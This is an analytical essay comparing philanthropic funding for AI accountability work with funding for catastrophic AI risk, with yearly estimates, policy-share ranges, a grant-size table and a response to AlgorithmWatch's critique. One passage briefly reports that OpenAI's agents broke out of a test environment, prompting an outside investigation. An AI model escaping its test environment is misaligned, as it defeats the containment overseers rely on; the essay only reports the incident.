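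The accountability estimate probably omits more funders than the catastrophic-risk estimate does. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reports that the fund's grantees named 41 philanthropic funders that already supported them. Few of those funders dealt directly with AI's effects, and most grantees received their money through programmes on democracy, human rights or social justice. The accountability estimate covers only about a dozen funders. If another 30 each gave $500,000 a year for this work, the 2026 total would rise to $105 million and the ratio would fall to 12–15.

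Some catastrophic-risk money is missing from the series too. A recruitment post by a Coefficient staff member, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, forecasts about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone in 2026, "plus more" from dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises. If that forecast covers only Good Ventures, the series is too low by whatever those other donors gave outside the funds it lists.

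### When definitions decide the answer

Catastrophic-risk funding was larger in 2025 and 2026 on any reasonable definition. Coefficient's main AI fund alone listed $324 million for 2025. The broad accountability total is about $164 million, including every McGovern AI grant. Adding a full year of Humanity AI's pledge would raise it to $264 million, which is still less than Coefficient's fund even though it counts some grants twice. Under the middle rule, accountability funding would have matched catastrophic-risk funding only if unrecorded accountability grants had reached about $430 million, more than half of what Ford approved for all its causes in 2024.

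Catastrophic-risk funding in 2026 is still about three times as large as accountability funding under assumptions that favor accountability. For catastrophic risk, this comparison counts only the grants on Coefficient's public list and uses the low figure for every other funder. For accountability, it counts Humanity AI's pledge as if its members had spent it and includes all of McGovern's AI grants.

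The balance in earlier years is less clear. Catastrophic-risk funding was probably larger in 2021–22, but its lead depended partly on unusual funding, namely the FTX Future Fund and the two cryptocurrency gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Without these, catastrophic-risk funding averaged about $90 million a year. That is more than the broad accountability figure of $70 million, but less than the roughly $98 million obtained by counting all of McGovern's $40 million commitment.

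Under the broad rule, accountability received more funding than catastrophic risk in 2023, mainly because of Knight's $30 million institute. Open Philanthropy's grants are undercounted, and correcting this could easily reverse the order.

The accountability figure for 2018–19 is almost entirely inferred, so the 2 to 1 ratio is little more than a guess. A wider definition would reverse it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that technology-minded donors were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into AI research and development in the late 2010s. Most of that money paid for building AI and belongs in neither series, but a careless count of "AI philanthropy" would include it and make catastrophic-risk funding look very small by comparison.

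### Policy, law and advocacy alone

Much catastrophic-risk money pays for technical research, which is expensive. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and for salaries that can attract top researchers. A group that sues over a biased welfare algorithm does not need a computing cluster. It is therefore fairer to compare only spending on policy, law and advocacy, though Coefficient does not publish a total for its governance grants.

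The best early evidence is Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect what AI does to society. It lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020, with a rough guess at how much of each supported governance. The guess was over 90% for 22 grants, between 35% and 90% for four, and below 35% for the other 11. CSET's grant was in the top band, so at least $49.5 million of it went to governance. That is over a third of the AI-risk programme's known grants up to early 2021, even without the other 36.

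According to the same article, Open Philanthropy was cautious about policy because it often could not tell whether a change, such as tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, would make a catastrophe more or less likely. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. Open Philanthropy faced this uncertainty more often in governance than in technical research.

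In 2025, governance received between about 5% and 52% of the $324 million listed for Coefficient's main AI fund, assuming all of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants came from that fund. Coefficient Giving says those grants totaled $157 million, which would leave at most $167 million for governance and anything else the fund supported. The lower limit is based on about $15 million received by two think tanks. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records $11.5 million over two years for that institute, and Open Philanthropy lists two grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI in February 2025, worth $3.4 million.

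The upper limit could still be too low, because some policy money never passes through the fund. Coefficient Giving says its policy work usually consists of advising other donors on grants they make themselves.

The narrow accountability total of $50 million is the closest match for catastrophic-risk policy funding, although it includes some research. If catastrophic-risk funders put 10% of their $512 million into policy in 2025, the two sides were about level. At 25%, catastrophic-risk policy received 2.6 times as much as accountability, and at 52%, about 5 times as much. The share was probably well above 10%, given how much of the early money went to governance. A ratio of between 2 and 5 to 1 in favor of catastrophic risk seems likely, compared with 10 to 1 for all spending under the same rule.

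In 2026, a policy share of only 3–4% would match accountability funding. Coefficient also seems to want to spend more on policy. In July it hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient supported from its early days. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he is building a separate team for US AI policy, while the existing governance team focuses on other countries and international agreements.

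In 2018–19, AI accountability and catastrophic AI risk received about the same amount of funding for policy work. CSET's grant, averaged over three years, comes to about $18 million a year, compared with a middle estimate of $20 million for all accountability work.

Some policy grants could serve both purposes. A law that requires companies to let outsiders test their models, for example, helps both people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about loss of control. Open Philanthropy's list includes a 2016 grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The funder said it would support work on immediate problems if it might also help with later ones. Ford Foundation's grant record *Institute for Advanced Study* lists $200,000 in November 2023 for a working group on AI policy that addresses both "near- and long-term harms".

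### The size and number of grants

Coefficient's governance grants are often much larger than the grants accountability groups receive. Its award to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is larger than the entire first round of Humanity AI's pooled fund, and about 23 times that round's standard grant of $500,000.

Large grants are not typical of all catastrophic-risk funders, however. The averages below use totals in millions of dollars, with euros converted at $1.10.

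| Funder and period | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving, main AI fund, 2025 | 189 | 324.3 | $1.7 million |
| MacArthur, grants aligned with Humanity AI | 8 | 10.0 | $1.25 million |
| Humanity AI, first pooled round, 2026 | 11 | 8.0 | $727,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round, 2026 | 115 | 63.1 | $549,000 |
| Ford, US technology grants, 2022 | 132 | 65.7 | $498,000 |
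| McGovern, accountability under the narrow rule, 2025 | 17 | 6.5 | $382,000 |
| European AI & Society Fund, renewals, 2026 | 14 | 2.0 | $141,000 |
| BlueDot Impact, grants up to November 2026 | 1,276 | 9.15 | $7,000 |

SFF's average grant is close to Ford's, and BlueDot makes hundreds of grants that would be too small for most foundations. The catastrophic-risk field can therefore fund a person's project for a few weeks as well as an institute that wants to hire 50 people. Accountability funders mostly make grants between those sizes. Coefficient's AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so its smaller grants were similar in size to those of accountability funders.

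SFF, which most people would class as a catastrophic-risk funder, also recommended $8.02 million through its Fairness Track in 2026. That is as much as Humanity AI's pool had paid out by then, though some of the SFF grants may be for AI for good and others closer to accountability.

The number of organisations on each side is harder to compare. SFF's 2026 round supported 114, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* covers 89 from the year before, though about 14% of that year's money went to causes other than AI. No accountability funder has published an AI-only list of similar length. Many European accountability groups piece together their budgets from funders with other priorities. The European AI & Society Fund found that groups in Germany had far more funding options than those in Spain and Poland.

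### AlgorithmWatch and the $336 million

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that long-term risk receives "outsized resources" while democratic governance and corporate accountability get pushed aside. As evidence, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* says that Open Philanthropy "directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment". Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

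Their explanation is that a method which multiplies even a tiny chance of extinction by the lives of all future generations will rank it above any harm to people now, however serious. They think this makes funders overlook risks with longer chains of causes. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a real catastrophe. They consider this a plausible route to collapse that receives far less attention than misaligned AI, but say that testing for such a bias would take further research.

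The $336 million from McAleese's overview of AI safety funding is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a running total, not a yearly budget. According to the original sentence, quoted by Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy had spent the money on AI safety since its founding in 2017. That averages $48 million a year over the seven years to 2023, compared with perhaps $20–50 million a year for accountability. The sentence also refers to AI safety generally, not specifically to alignment.

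The claim that catastrophic-risk funders have more resources was right about the direction, although the figure given for it did not show this. Newer figures support it much better. Coefficient committed more than $336 million in August 2026 alone. The middle estimate for 2025 is a ratio of about 6 to 1 in favour of catastrophic risk, and catastrophic-risk funders probably spend more on policy alone too.

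Müller and Spielkamp's claim about influence needs evidence other than spending totals. They point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is a fair example of access, but a fellowship costs very little compared with $336 million. If one well-placed adviser can matter that much, a funder's total spending is a poor measure of its influence.

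Technical researchers can also gain access to AI companies. The Next Web reports that Coefficient awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, separate from the $70 million announced in September 2026. In 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from the evaluator METR, investigating how the company's agents had broken out of a test environment. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended having a grantee in that role. Without philanthropy, there might have been no such outside investigators, but the arrangement also means that one foundation helps determine who examines an AI company.

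The best reply to AlgorithmWatch is that a larger sum is not evidence of greater need or influence. Computing and researchers' salaries cost more than most advocacy, so equal budgets would not buy equal amounts of work. It is also unclear whether accountability groups lost anything, since Good Ventures might otherwise have spent the money on malaria. The donor's identity also matters in policy work. Coefficient Giving says conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. By that reasoning, a small grant from a foundation that suits the campaign can help it more than a large one from Good Ventures.

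A lead of several to one in policy funding would be a real advantage, though it would not guarantee influence. A group that can afford ten full-time policy staff can attend more hearings and draft more amendments than a group with two.

### Whether near-term harms are less neglected

Some people on the EA Forum have argued that donors who look for neglected causes should prioritize extinction risk from AI. They say that job losses, bias and misinformation are easy to see, so society will deal with them without much help from these donors, and that extinction risk attracts less money because it is less visible.

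That is no longer true of philanthropy. Since at least 2025, accountability work has received less funding than catastrophic-risk work under every counting rule. The view was easier to defend in 2018 or 2019, when the totals were close enough that which was larger depended on the definition.

Philanthropy is only part of what society spends on AI's near-term harms. Courts and regulators already enforce laws on discrimination and privacy, and universities employ many people who study bias. No one in this debate has a total for that work, but it could be much larger than the $85 million that mainstream foundations gave in 2025. If so, near-term harms would be less neglected overall than catastrophic risk, even though they receive less from foundations.

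Governments and companies also pay for work on catastrophic risk, and the amounts are growing. Manifund lists a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute, backed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as philanthropists. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. A fair test of whether accountability or catastrophic risk is neglected would have to count government and company money for both.

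Funding totals alone can't show whether a field is neglected, because that also depends on the size of the problem. Climate philanthropy in 2023 was 6 to 12 times as large as catastrophic-risk giving will be in 2026. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone may reasonably call $1.6 billion for catastrophic risk far too little. Others who think that outcome very unlikely, and see people losing benefits today because of a faulty algorithm, could say the same of $90 million for accountability.

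Donors mostly need to know what an additional dollar would do. In catastrophic risk, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A new grantmaker could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, which is more than the middle estimate for all accountability funding in 2026.

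A commenter on the post found this hard to believe and named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The post's author replied that an organisation with such a gap may want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer. It may also be able to do useful work with the money but fall short of Coefficient's standard, or it may still be in the queue for a grant. An independent donor can help with at least the first of these problems. Coefficient estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, though it has an interest in making this claim because it wants more donors to join.

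Accountability funders seem to have the reverse problem, with more good proposals than they have money to fund. Even if only one in five of the proposals that the European AI & Society Fund rejected in 2022 was good, about 26 worthwhile projects would have gone without a grant. Funding them at the size of that year's awards would have cost about €3.5 million.
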